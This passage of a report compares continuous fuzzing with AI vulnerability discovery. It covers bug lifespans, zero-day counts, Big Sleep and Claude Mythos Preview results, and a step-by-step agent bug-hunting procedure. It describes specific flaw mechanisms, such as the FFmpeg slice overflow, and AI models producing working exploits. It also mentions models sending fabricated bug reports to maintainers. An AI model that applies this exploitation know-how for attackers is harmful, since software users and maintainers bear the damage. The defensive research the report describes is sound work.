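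### How long bugs last in fuzzed code

Ding and Le Goues collected 23,907 bug reports on 316 projects, dating from May 2016 to October 2020. The median bug turned up five days after it entered the code, and the median repair took another 5.3 days. Developers made 90% of these repairs within the 90-day disclosure deadline.

In *What Happens When We Fuzz?*, Keller, Meyers and Meneely (2023) estimated a median bug lifespan of 324 days. They started from 44,102 reports on 562 projects, looked for the code change that fixed each bug, and traced the altered lines back to the change that had probably introduced the bug. This worked for about 8,000 of the reports.

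The two medians differ mostly because the two teams measured from different dates. Ding and Le Goues counted from when OSS-Fuzz's builds began to fail, which can't be earlier than when the project joined OSS-Fuzz. Keller and colleagues counted from when someone wrote the faulty code, and 47% of the bugs they traced were older than the project's fuzzing. So in a project that already has continuous fuzzing, a new bug that the fuzzer can reach usually lasts for days, not months. But neither median includes bugs that nobody has found, so both understate how long bugs last.

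When Ding and Le Goues gathered their data, 5,148 of the bugs (22%) were still open, half of them for more than 437 days. Just over half of the open bugs were flaky, meaning the saved input didn't reliably reproduce them. The other 2,464 were reproducible, and nearly all had passed the deadline, so anyone could download an input that triggered the failure. Many of these were probably of little use to an attacker, since over a third only made a program run too long or use too much memory. Developers were much quicker to fix the most dangerous common type, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory, taking a median of 2.8 days.

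### Discovery falls to a floor

The best evidence on long-run bug discovery comes from Shirai, Nourry and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing*. They studied about 1.12 million fuzzing sessions in 878 projects with at least 365 coverage measurements each. A session is normally the fuzzing that follows one day's build. They calculated the share of projects in which the first session found a bug, then did the same for each later session, continuing past the 2,000th. They counted only bugs that developers later fixed, so the true shares are somewhat higher.

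| Session | Projects in which it found a bug | Share expected under Anderson's $k/t$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 36% | 36% |
| 2nd | 20% | 18% |
| 26th | 4.9% | 1.4% |
| 1,000th | about 2% | 0.04% |

The last column roughly estimates the share by dividing the first session's 36% by the session number. The estimate fits the second session well but later sessions badly. After the 26th session, the observed share stayed close to a median of 2.19% and drifted down only slightly. For a project with one session a day, the fuzzer would find something new on about eight days a year.

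The illustrative model predicts a floor like this in a steady state, but the same floor could also appear if fuzzers were slowly working their way into old code. Keller and colleagues have evidence on this point. They fitted a straight line to each project's bug reports over time and found a falling trend in 94.6% of projects. When they removed bugs older than the fuzzing, only 51.9% still showed a fall, about what chance would produce. The early decline therefore came largely from old bugs running out, and the flow of new ones did not clearly shrink. Developers also do not seem to have learned from the reports to write many fewer bugs, although project growth could have hidden some improvement.

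### What restarts the discoveries

The average is eight days a year, but the pattern is very uneven. In the projects with more than 200 bugs, Ding and Le Goues found long quiet periods broken by sudden spikes, which can overwhelm maintainers.

New code is one cause. Shirai and colleagues found that coverage had changed in about 80% of the sessions that found a bug, but in only 39% of those that didn't. The change was often a drop, probably because developers had just added a lot of code that the fuzzer did not yet reach. Shirai and colleagues also cite work by Zhu and others that attributes 77% of bugs found by fuzzing to recent code changes. In Keller's data, 53% of the traced bugs entered the code after fuzzing began.

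Discoveries also restart when someone improves the harness. Görz, Schilling and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation*, examined 9,609 harness versions from 342 OSS-Fuzz projects. They compared the weeks before and after each update and found a burst of bugs in the first few days after an update. Developers often update a harness because they have just added a feature, so some of the burst could have come from the new feature. To account for this, they divided the number of bugs by the number of changed lines, and the increase remained. After the burst, the number of bugs per changed line was fairly constant, even when developers didn't update the harness again. This is further evidence that the floor consists mainly of bugs in new code.

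If almost every input crashes a program in the same place, the fuzzer rarely gets any further, and OSS-Fuzz labels the bug a "fuzz blocker". Ding and Le Goues report that developers took a median of 12 days to fix fuzz blockers and four to fix comparable bugs. Once a blocker is fixed, the fuzzer can enter code that it has barely tested. ClusterFuzz adds to the resulting spike in bug discoveries by giving more machine time to harnesses that are reaching new code.

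A program may therefore still have many bugs when fuzzing finds few new ones. The effort needed to find each new bug grows exponentially for someone who repeats the same search, but an attacker who writes a better harness than the project's own finds many bugs quickly at first.

### Programs without continuous fuzzing

Unix utilities offer a rough comparison, because most of them appear to have had no routine fuzzing. Miller, Zhang and Heymann (2021), in *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing*, repeated Barton Miller's original experiment on current systems. Random input crashed or hung 12% of the utilities on Linux, 16% on macOS and 19% on FreeBSD. The earlier rates were 9% for Linux in 1995 and 7% for macOS in 2006, so reliability appeared to have got worse.

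That comparison is a little unfair to the newer programs because the 2020 tests used inputs of up to about 100 megabytes, while the earlier studies used at most 100 kilobytes. Three of the nine Linux failures needed inputs larger than 100 kilobytes. Without them, the Linux rate would be 8%, about the same as a quarter-century earlier. The set of utilities tested had also changed.

Still, no improvement in 25 years is a poor result for a test that takes almost no resources to run. Several of the bugs dated from 1994, before the second fuzzing study came out. Simple random testing could have found them at any time, but apparently nobody with the power to fix them ran it regularly.

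In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (Shafique, Miller and Heymann, 2026), the same group tested the latest human-written versions of ten Linux utilities as a baseline for judging AI-written code. They found 19 distinct failures in eight of the utilities. The old random method found eight of the 19, including six that AFL++ did not find. Three of those six were in a program on which they didn't run AFL++. One crash in dash, a program that runs typed commands, came from a type of mistake that the group had described in its first paper.

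### Code that no harness reaches

Projects in OSS-Fuzz can still have untested code. Görz and colleagues grouped projects by coverage into those below 20%, between 20% and 50%, and above 50%. Few were in the top group, although Google pays rewards for reaching 50%. Fuzzing found more bugs per changed line in projects with higher coverage, at least up to about 50%. Above that level, there was too little data to show a pattern.

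These percentages overstate how much of the projects' code is fuzzed. In many projects, the compiler discards any code that no harness can reach, and the lines are counted only afterward, so the figure is a share of the reachable code. A library could have a reported coverage of 80% and still contain entire features that no fuzzer has run.

Shirai and colleagues found that median coverage across all projects rose almost without interruption as the number of sessions grew, with a correlation of 0.96, but the median correlation within individual projects was only 0.006. Fewer projects had reached the higher session numbers, so part of the overall rise may only reflect better harnesses in the projects that had been enrolled longest. In Mbed TLS, an encryption library, coverage fell steadily over more than 2,200 reports because the library kept growing while the fuzzer ran about as many lines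 as before.

Harnesses do not usually decay quickly. Görz and colleagues found that average coverage barely fell when developers left a harness alone, and that about 5% of harness programs lost more than five percentage points of coverage within six months of their last update. But they excluded harnesses that had stopped working, and 18% of the daily coverage reports were missing, mostly because the build had failed. On those days, the project's latest code may have received little or no fuzzing.

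A partial failure is worse in one respect, because nobody is alerted. Curl is a widely used program and library for transferring data over the internet. At the end of 2022, the OpenSSL build used in its fuzzing stopped working. Some of curl's harnesses did not need OpenSSL and kept running, so the project still appeared to be under test. According to Görz and colleagues, curl's fuzzing was ineffective for about a year before the developers fixed the problem in early 2024.

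Other gaps came from ordinary development. Apache Arrow, a data-processing library, added versions of the same routines for different types of processor, but the fuzzing machines ran only the version for their own type. In the communications library open62541, a new check made the program stop early on a certain type of message. Many of the fuzzer's stored inputs contained such a message, so they no longer reached the code after the check. Görz and colleagues have since worked with the OSS-Fuzz team to show developers when coverage drops like this.

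### libwebp: a flaw the fuzzers missed

A bug can also survive in code with a working harness. Chrome and Safari both use libwebp, Google's library for displaying pictures in the WebP format. Fuzzers are best at testing this kind of software, and OSS-Fuzz was testing libwebp. On 6 September 2023, Apple's security team reported a serious flaw in it to Chrome's developers. A fix appeared in the library's public code the next day, and Chrome had one within five days of the report. Attackers were already using the flaw. According to Isosceles' *The WebP 0day*, this was likely also the flaw behind BLASTPASS, an attack on iPhones that Apple had addressed on 7 September.

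The library reserved a fixed amount of memory for some of its tables, based on sizes worked out in advance, and a malformed picture could make it write beyond that memory. Coverage feedback probably didn't help the fuzzers much, because ordinary pictures already run the code that fills these tables. A picture that came close to overflowing a table would produce much the same coverage as any other, so the fuzzer would have discarded it. AFL has the same problem when a program checks a four-byte number all at once.

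SRLabs' *Advanced fuzzing unmasks elusive vulnerabilities* describes how a more elaborate AFL++ set-up can find such bugs. SRLabs concludes that OSS-Fuzz would need a redesign to find this bug and others like it (quoted in Hasnain 2023). It recommends long campaigns that use several techniques, including splitting comparisons into smaller ones, as laf-intel does, and, in smaller projects, solving constraints, as SAGE does. SRLabs knew what kind of bug it was looking for, so its success doesn't show that the same set-up would have found the flaw in time. But these techniques were not new in 2023, and an attacker can spend months on one library, while OSS-Fuzz has to serve more than a thousand projects with much the same set-up.

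How the attackers found the bug is unknown. They may have used an unusual fuzzer or read the code by hand.

### CVE-2019-2215: a fix that did not reach phones

Google's syzkaller is a fuzzer for kernels, the parts of operating systems that control the hardware and keep programs separate. A service called syzbot runs it continuously on Linux. In November 2017, syzbot reported that Binder, the part of Android's kernel that passes messages between programs, could keep using memory after freeing it. Continuous fuzzing worked as intended at first, and developers fixed the bug in February 2018 in Linux 4.14 and three versions of the Android kernel.

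However, the fix never appeared in any of Android's monthly security bulletins, and many phones already on sale didn't receive it. In 2019, a researcher at Google's Project Zero was trying to identify a bug from a description of an exploit for Android phones (Stone, 2019). She compared the description with the Binder bug and about 25 other changes to Binder between two models of Google's Pixel phone. Only the Binder bug matched every detail. It is now listed as CVE-2019-2215 in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

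The description claimed that the Pixel 3 was not affected. Since that phone came out on 18 October 2018, Project Zero's *CVE-2019-2215* infers that the attackers wrote their documents after that date, at least eight months after the fix. It is unclear whether they had found the bug before syzkaller did. If they had, the fuzzer rediscovered their zero-day, but they could still exploit it after the fix. Otherwise, the public report or the public fix may have shown them where to look. In this report's terms, the bug had been an N-day since February 2018, but for the owner of an affected phone it was as bad as a zero-day because there was no update to install.

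Some kernel bug reports wait a long time for a repair in Linux itself. Ding and Le Goues cite research on 2,269 bugs that syzbot found in four kernels, in which the median repair took 38 days for Linux and under 20 for the others. These medians leave out reports that nobody has closed, so they understate the wait. Some reports are also very hard to act on because the bug can't be reproduced. In a separate effort to fuzz the Linux kernels that businesses use, only 41 of 132 bugs were reproducible. Syzbot sends its reports to public mailing lists straight away, so an attacker can read about an open kernel bug as soon as a developer can. OSS-Fuzz keeps its reports private at first.

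After the repair, each company that ships its own version of the kernel has to notice the fix and copy it. CVE entries can alert companies to fixes, but Ding and Le Goues could link only 98 of OSS-Fuzz's bugs to an entry. Although most of the other bugs were too minor to need one, OSS-Fuzz had found thousands of serious memory errors by then. A company that relied on CVE entries to decide which fixes to take would have missed the fixes for nearly all of these errors.

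### Were attackers worse off?

No record exists of how many zero-days attackers hold. The closest substitute is the number they have been caught using, which Charrier and colleagues count for Google.

| Year | Exploited zero-days | In enterprise products | In operating systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 | no figure | 33 |
| 2024 | 78 | 36 | 31 |
| 2025 | 90 | 43 | 39 |

The total has had no lasting fall and is still higher than before 2021. But the targets have changed. Browsers made up a large share in 2021 and 2022 but less than 10% in 2025, or at most eight zero-days. The share in products that companies buy, such as firewalls and remote-access systems, rose to 48%, the highest so far.

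Browsers are among the most heavily fuzzed programs in the world, but a more recent change is a better explanation than fuzzing for the fall in attackers' use of browser zero-days after 2022. ClusterFuzz came fully online for Chrome at the end of 2011, and attackers were still using many browser zero-days ten years later. Fuzzing could have had a delayed effect as the stock of old bugs ran down.

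Sandboxes are one possible explanation. A sandbox confines the part of the browser that handles web pages, so an attacker who takes over that part needs at least one more vulnerability to reach the rest of the computer. All the browser sandbox escapes that Google examined in 2025 went through the operating system or the hardware, for example through the software for a phone's graphics chip, and none relied on a general weakness in the sandbox. This suggests that browser makers had strengthened the sandbox. It would also mean that some zero-days were counted under operating systems instead of browsers.

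Sandboxes also make the totals harder to interpret, because attackers may need several vulnerabilities to get past them. Several of the attacks uncovered in 2025 used three or more. If every attack needed three, 90 zero-days would be enough for only 30 attacks. Better defences can therefore raise the number of zero-days even while attackers get less for their effort.

Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most of the memory errors that fuzzers look for. Miller and colleagues tested 14 utilities rewritten in Rust, of which three hung and none crashed. The sample is small and the programs are simple, but the result is what one would expect. When developers write new code in such a language, $b$ for this type of bug falls, even if nobody fuzzes the code. Both this change and fuzzing would reduce the number of memory errors, so their effects can't be told apart in the record of zero-days.

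Changes in detection can raise or lower the count. Researchers recovered more complete sets of vulnerabilities from attacks in 2025 than in earlier years, when they sometimes found only one, and this raised the total. Charrier and colleagues also think that attackers have become better at hiding, which may explain part of the fall in browser zero-days.

Normal year-to-year variation in these totals could easily hide even a substantial benefit from fuzzing. OSS-Fuzz was finding about 155 vulnerabilities a month by 2025, or nearly 1,900 a year. If one in a hundred would otherwise have become a zero-day that someone caught in use, fuzzing would have prevented about 19 a year, which is less than the drop of 22 between 2023 and 2024.

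Attackers probably moved to enterprise products partly because fuzzing and other defences drove them away from browsers, and partly because enterprise products became more attractive. One firewall or remote-access system can give access to a whole company. Continuous fuzzing also protects these products less well. OSS-Fuzz accepts only open-source projects, and many enterprise products are closed-source, so their security depends on how well each maker tests them.

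Many of the flaws are also a type that ordinary fuzzing misses. Memory errors made up only about 35% of the zero-days in 2025. In enterprise products, attackers often used flaws that let them inject commands through a web form or bypass a login check. These flaws don't crash the program, so to detect them a fuzzer needs a special sanitizer or a precise rule about what the program should refuse.

Charrier and colleagues count 14 zero-days in 2025 in devices at the edge of a company's network, such as routers and security appliances, and believe the true number was higher. Most of these devices can't run the monitoring software that detects attacks on ordinary computers, so an attacker can use a zero-day on them for longer before anyone finds it.

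## 2023 to 2026: how AI bug-finding works and how it differs from fuzzing

In 2023, OSS-Fuzz still depended on people to write its harnesses. Google used language models for this task before using them to look for vulnerabilities directly.

In August 2023, the OSS-Fuzz team began asking a model to write harnesses. They compiled each one and returned any compiler errors to the model so it could try again. In tinyxml2, a library that reads XML files, coverage rose from 38% to 69% without human help, according to the trade publication SecurityWeek. Google (2023) estimated that a person would have needed at least a day to match this, and several years to do the same for every project in OSS-Fuzz. With a new harness for OpenSSL, the team also rediscovered a flaw from 2022 in code that fuzzing had not covered before.

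Google reported that by late 2024, AI-written harnesses had added over 370,000 lines of coverage in 272 projects and found 26 new vulnerabilities. OSS-Fuzz as a whole had found about 26 a week over its eight years, but these 26 were in projects that had already been fuzzed for hundreds of thousands of hours. One of them, in OpenSSL, had probably been there for two decades, and Google doubts that any existing human-written harness could have found it. Another was in cJSON, a library for a common data format, in a function that already had a human-written harness. A fuzzer can run every line of a function and still miss a bug, because the function may behave differently under different settings.

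In all of this work, an ordinary fuzzer still searched for the bugs. The model took over the supporting tasks, which by 2024 included running each new harness, fixing its errors and sorting the crashes.

### Big Sleep and the AI Cyber Challenge

In 2024, Big Sleep, a joint project of Google's Project Zero and its AI laboratory DeepMind, used the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro to search for flaws directly. Willison (2024) explains that it looked for variants, meaning new cases of a mistake already found and fixed elsewhere. Attackers kept exploiting variants of patched flaws that fuzzing was not catching. Variants are common, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that most flaws discovered each year follow known patterns.

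Big Sleep's first real find was a memory error in SQLite, a widely used database engine. Google's researchers reported it to SQLite's developers in early October 2024, and the developers fixed it the same day (Project Zero, 2024). The flaw had not yet appeared in an official release, so it never joined the latent stock of flaws in released software. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers could not find the same flaw by fuzzing.

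In August 2025, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for automatic systems that find and fix vulnerabilities. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs. By DARPA's count, the finalists' systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied patches for 11. The average cost was about $152 per task. The teams combined language models with fuzzers and other older tools, so it isn't possible to tell from the results how much each contributed.

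### How an agent looks for a vulnerability

A language model that only reads code can easily produce a convincing report of a bug that doesn't exist. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, received many of these. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) describes one in which the supposedly faulty function did not exist and the sender's record of the crash was made up. Stenberg stopped paying for bug reports on 1 February 2026. Reports kept coming later that year, but most were of high quality.

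Part of the improvement probably came from agents. An agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a compiler or a debugger, and choose its next step from the results. It can run the program to check whether a suspected bug is real. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe the fairly simple procedure that Anthropic uses:

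1. Put the program and its source code in a container, an isolated environment with no internet access.
2. Ask the model to rate each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain an interesting bug. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that reads data from the internet or checks logins might get a 5.
3. Start a separate agent on each file, beginning with the highest-rated, and ask it to find a vulnerability. If every agent chose its own starting point, hundreds might return the same bug.
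4. The agent reads the code, forms a hypothesis about a mistake, and runs the program to test it. It repeats this as often as it needs to.
5. The agent reports either that it found no bug, or a bug with an input that demonstrates it and steps to reproduce it.
6. A second agent receives the report and checks whether the bug is real and important. This removes bugs that would affect almost nobody.

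A fuzzer and an AI agent would find the photo viewer's bug in different ways. The fuzzer would damage thousands of pictures until one happened to have a false width, and AddressSanitizer would stop the program when it overwrote memory. The agent could read the code that takes the width from the file, see that the program never checks it against the amount of data, and make one picture to test whether a false width triggers the bug. The fuzzer doesn't need to represent what a width is for, but it needs many runs, while the agent may need only one or two, each far more expensive.

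Google's Chrome team built a similar system with some additions. Its agents can consult all of Chrome's past vulnerabilities and its full code history. Developers write notes on which parts of the program should trust which others, and a separate "critic" agent uses these notes to judge each finding. Google also searches the same code several times, because a model's output varies from run to run.

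### The tests of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source libraries by February 2026, according to Fortune (2026). In April, the company announced a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic expects such models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run but feared the transition, so it first gave Mythos Preview only to selected companies and open-source developers.

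One of its tests used about a thousand projects from OSS-Fuzz. Carlini and colleagues ran each model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where outside data enters the code. They graded the worst crash the model could cause on a scale from 1, a basic crash, to 5, complete control over what the program does next.

| Worst crash | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
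| Tiers 1 and 2 | about 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Tiers 3 and 4 | 1 | a handful |
| Tier 5 | 0 | 10 |

The number of crashes roughly doubled, but the larger change was at the top of the severity scale. The test compares models with each other, not with a fuzzer, and some minor crashes could be bugs that OSS-Fuzz had already reported but nobody had fixed. The ten crashes at tier 5 are harder to dismiss because they were in fully patched programs from a collection that Google fuzzes continuously.

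FFmpeg, a library that many services use to decode video, shows how a bug can survive extensive fuzzing. In the common H.264 format, each frame consists of one or more slices. FFmpeg keeps a table of which slice each block belongs to, and uses the number 65,535 to mean "none". The code never checked that a frame had fewer slices than that. If a frame has enough slices, one of them is numbered 65,535, which the decoder cannot distinguish from "none", and it writes outside its memory. The underlying mistake dates from 2003, and a change in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability.

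Real videos have only a few slices per frame, so a fuzzer would have to add tens of thousands to trigger the bug. Coverage feedback helps little, because AFL treats all repetition counts from 128 upwards as the same and therefore doesn't favor a frame with 60,000 slices over one with 200. *From Coverage to Causes* (Ganguly and Menzies, 2025) describes the same weakness in fuzzers for JavaScript engines, which often discard dangerous inputs because those inputs add no coverage. Someone who reads FFmpeg's code can see the problem directly, since the table can store numbers only up to 65,535 and the slice counter has no limit.

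The FFmpeg flaw lets an attacker write a few bytes in the wrong place, and Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to exploit. A flaw in OpenBSD was more dangerous, because anyone who could connect to an OpenBSD machine could crash it remotely. That flaw was 27 years old, so it was present throughout Ozment and Schechter's study of OpenBSD, which they chose for its attention to security.

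The OpenBSD search that found the 27-year-old flaw took a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found it cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would do so, so the cost of the whole search is the fairer figure. The FFmpeg search took several hundred runs, cost about $10,000 and found several other important flaws. A small company or a criminal group could afford either search.

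Professional reviewers checked 198 of the model's reports by hand. Their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. Anthropic sends its most serious findings to reviewers first, so the rest may be less reliable. By 2 November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings from Claude models and confirmed 94.2% as real, according to Anthropic (2026). The 94.2% includes bugs that others had already reported and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix.

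Stenberg's experience was less favourable. He considers AI very good at finding bugs but weak at judging how much they matter for security, and says polished reports are often wrong about this. Both accounts may be right, because Anthropic filters its findings before anyone outside sees them, while curl receives reports from anyone using any model. A maintainer also knows better than an outside reviewer how people use the program.

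### From finding bugs to exploiting them

A fuzzer finds crashes, but a person then has to work out whether they are exploitable. In early 2026, AI still had largely the same limitation. Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to exploit vulnerabilities the model had found in Firefox, and it succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000 in total. Finding the bugs had been about ten times cheaper than exploiting them.

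Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when Carlini and colleagues used it to repeat the experiment on Firefox's JavaScript engine. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically to write exploits, and attributes the change to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model in the evening for a way to take over a program remotely, and had a working exploit the next morning.

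Later models have gone further. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) reports five complete attacks that the company built with an unreleased research model. One ran an attacker's code in Chrome, and another did so on Linux machines without any action from the user. The other three affected Safari, Android's lock screen and Windows.

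XBOW, a security company, has given the clearest figures on time. A full attack on Chrome has to break into the browser and then escape its sandbox. *Zero to Calc in Six Days* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2026) estimates that this took four people six to nine months before language models. XBOW's first attempt with AI took two months, and its second took six days in August 2026. XBOW has a commercial interest in these figures, but Google paid $250,000 for the second attack, which is good evidence that it worked. XBOW also ran many searches in parallel, so the cost may have fallen less than the time.

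Charlie Miller and Ben Nagy spent much of their effort on this stage, which defenders can largely skip. A tool that also writes exploits therefore removes more work for attackers than a fuzzer did.

### Project Zero compares Big Sleep with a fuzzer

*Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compared AI with a good fuzzer on the same code, which none of the results above do. The code was V8, the part of Chrome that runs the JavaScript code in web pages. Google uses both Big Sleep and a fuzzer called Fuzzilli to test V8 automatically. Groß helped create Fuzzilli, so he had no obvious reason to favour the AI.

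Randomly changing the text of a JavaScript program usually breaks its grammar, so V8 rejects it immediately. One solution is to generate programs from grammatical rules, as Fratric (2021) did with Domato, a fuzzer that found over 40 vulnerabilities in WebKit, the engine behind Safari. Fuzzilli instead builds its programs in an intermediate language, a simpler notation that it can alter safely and then translate into JavaScript. *Using Historical Information for Fuzzing JavaScript Engines* explains that the resulting programs are valid in both grammar and meaning. Fuzzilli also uses coverage to guide its search, as AFL does.

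Fuzzilli runs continuously on many machines, and the first machines usually pick up a change to V8 within a few hours. Big Sleep runs once a day. It reads the latest changes and, if it finds a bug, writes a JavaScript program that demonstrates it. Both send their results through ClusterFuzz to Chrome's bug tracker.

Groß counted the reports from April to September 2026, the first six months in which Big Sleep ran automatically. The tool that did best depended on what he counted.

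| Reports counted | Fuzzilli | Big Sleep |
|---|---|---|
| All | 316 | 441 |
| Classed as vulnerabilities | 178 | 95 |
| Vulnerabilities that led to a fix, without duplicates | 37 | 45 |

Many of Big Sleep's early reports concerned V8's settings and had little effect on security, so its total falls sharply in the second row. Many of Fuzzilli's reports were duplicates. In May, for example, ClusterFuzz filed a Fuzzilli report and closed it the same day, most likely because developers had just fixed the same bug under another report. ClusterFuzz had not matched the two crashes because they looked slightly different. The last row is the most useful, and Groß calls the result there roughly a tie, with a small advantage for Big Sleep.

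Fuzzilli and Big Sleep overlapped on only 25% of the specific bugs. This understates how many bugs both tools could find, because once a developer fixes a bug that Fuzzilli found, Big Sleep can't report it. Groß therefore ran separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 and estimated that both tools could have found roughly 60% of them.

If these percentages are shares of all the distinct vulnerabilities found, a 25% overlap means that both tools found about 16, Big Sleep alone found 29 and Fuzzilli alone found 21. With a 60% overlap, both would have found about 31, Big Sleep alone 14 and Fuzzilli alone 6. A defender who used only Fuzzilli would miss 14 to 29 of Big Sleep's 45 vulnerabilities, or roughly a third to two thirds. A defender who used only Big Sleep would miss 6 to 21 of Fuzzilli's 37. Groß recommends using both.

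A well-fuzzed program can therefore still contain many bugs that an attacker could find with an AI agent. The protection that years of fuzzing give in Böhme and Falk's model is much weaker against a search whose overlap with fuzzing is 25%, or even 60%.

Both tools were mostly testing new code, so the comparison shows which bugs each one catches as developers write them. This is closer to a long-run effect than a short-run one. The Mythos Preview tests, by contrast, mostly found bugs that had accumulated in older code. V8 is also an unusually hard target for an AI to beat fuzzing on, because it has a fuzzer designed specifically for it, which few programs do.

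The maintainer of radare2, a program for analysing software, had a very different result with old code. He had tested it for years with fuzzers and sanitizers, and had already fixed everything that an OpenAI tool found earlier in 2026. In October he signed up for Anthropic's free scanner and received 372 reports. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) says he tested every report and found no false positives. He maintains the program's million lines of code as a hobby, mostly alone.

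No reliable comparison of the costs of fuzzing and AI bug-finding exists. Google has put some effort into making ClusterFuzz efficient but has not done the same for Big Sleep, and Groß thinks neither system is close to its lowest possible cost per bug.

### Which bugs each method misses

According to the Chrome team, fuzzing is still especially good at finding bugs that arise between distant parts of the code or from several seemingly unrelated operations. An agent that reads one file or one change at a time may miss these bugs. It first has to form a hypothesis, whereas a fuzzer tries millions of combinations without one, including some that nobody would think to try.

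Fuzzers are bad at finding bugs that depend on timing. In a talk on Fuzzilli, Groß and Smith say concurrency bugs remain hard to find. These occur when two parts of a program run at once and interfere with each other, so the same input may crash the program on one run and not on the next. Fuzzers also miss bugs like those in FFmpeg and libwebp, where code coverage doesn't show that an input is getting closer to triggering the bug.

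The largest difference is in logic bugs, where a program breaks one of its own rules without crashing, as when a login check accepts the wrong password. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) reports a test of four ways to find them with AI. The team took 21 known logic bugs from four open-source projects, nine of them in SQLite, and gave Claude Mythos 5 the code from before each fix. A method succeeded if the model produced an input for which the old and fixed versions gave different results. The team ran each method three times per bug.

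| Method | Bugs found from the code alone | Bugs found when told the rule |
|---|---|---|
| An agent reviews the code | 11 | 20 |
| The model tries to prove informally that the code is correct | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing with the model's help | 0 | 1 |
| Solving constraints with the model's help | 0 | 2 |

These figures come from *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026). In the last method, which resembles SAGE, the model identified 13 bugs while reading the code, but the solver confirmed only two. Fuzzing found just one bug even when the rule to check was known and a crash was not needed to detect a violation. The fuzzer still had to reach the one situation in which the program broke the rule. A long campaign with a well-designed harness might have done better.

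Newer models did better on the same test. In code review without hints, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Opus 4.5 found five, and Mythos 5.2 found 15. The first and last of these models are little more than a year apart. All 21 bugs were already public, so some of them may have been in the newer models' training data. But the team also found new logic bugs in macOS, Linux and the Rust compiler, which could not have been in any model's training data.

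AI can also prove that a program lacks certain bugs, which fuzzing can't do. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Such a proof covers every possible input, but only for the property someone chose to prove. These proofs had previously taken experts years and were impractical for most software.

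### Writing the fix

Fuzzers don't write fixes, although rerunning the saved input that triggered a bug helps developers test a fix. For Chrome, a fixing agent proposes several versions of a patch and a critic agent picks the best. Other agents write tests before a developer reviews the result, which can save weeks of work. By July 2026, models were drafting fixes for most of Chrome's vulnerabilities.

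AI-written fixes are less dependable without that much checking. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on fixing six serious and complicated vulnerabilities. A fix counted as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and changed nothing else, and both models had a low success rate. Some patches passed the tests but left the underlying mistake in place. The six flaws were harder than average, and newer models may do better. Still, a fix that only looks complete is dangerous because attackers can learn from it where to look.

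For curl, assessing a report usually takes longer than writing the fix. Stenberg says each report takes hours or days to assess, and better reports take longer. Few reports include a fix. He also receives duplicates, because several people run the same tools on the same code. The duplicates fit Chauvin's expectation that attackers and defenders with the same model would find many of the same bugs.

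| | Fuzzing | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Setup labour | A harness for each part of the code, and upkeep as the code changes | A working copy of the program and a short prompt, plus a system to run and check many agents |
| Skill needed | Expertise to set up the fuzzer and interpret crashes | Very little to start a search, but still an expert to judge many of the results |
| Kinds of bug | Mainly memory errors, including ones from unlikely combinations of operations | Memory errors and logic bugs, especially where the mistake is visible in the code |
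| Confirming a finding | The saved input usually reproduces the failure | The same for memory errors, but logic bugs have no general test |
| Writing exploits | No | Yes, including full attacks on browsers by 2026 |
| Writing fixes | No | Yes, but often incomplete for difficult flaws |
| Cost | Very low per test, but exponentially more for each new bug | Under $20 per run in the OpenBSD search, with no reliable comparison per bug |
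| Speed of improvement | Gradual, with some useful techniques still not in routine use years later | From 1 to 15 of 21 logic bugs in little more than a year |

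## 2026: the claim that AI will follow the path of fuzzing, and the replies

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Carlini and colleagues compared it with a fuzzer. They write that the first large-scale fuzzers did help attackers find vulnerabilities faster, as people had feared. Fuzzers such as AFL later became an essential part of defence, and Carlini and colleagues expect AI models to do the same "eventually". They think defenders will gain more than attackers once both sides have adapted, because defenders will direct their resources more efficiently and fix bugs before new code ships. They also say that attackers could gain more in the short term if AI companies release models carelessly, and that the transition may be turbulent whatever the companies do.

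Anthropic sells these models, so it has a commercial interest in forecasting a good outcome for defenders. In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, Schneier also suspects that the company limited access because it had to, and presented this as the responsible choice. Mythos Preview was very expensive to run, Anthropic apparently lacked the resources to offer it to everyone, and hints of dangerous abilities could raise the company's valuation. But Schneier accepts that AI models have become very good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and his own forecast is much like Anthropic's.

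About 50 organisations had early access to Mythos Preview, according to *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay by Schneier and David Lie. These organisations' head start lasted less than two months, because by May anyone could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the UK's AI Security Institute found comparable. Other software makers had no head start. In the illustrative model above, a one-month head start for defenders lowers the peak number of bugs in attackers' hands from 250 to about 150, and a six-month head start lowers it to 12.

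Anthropic's argument depends on five premises:

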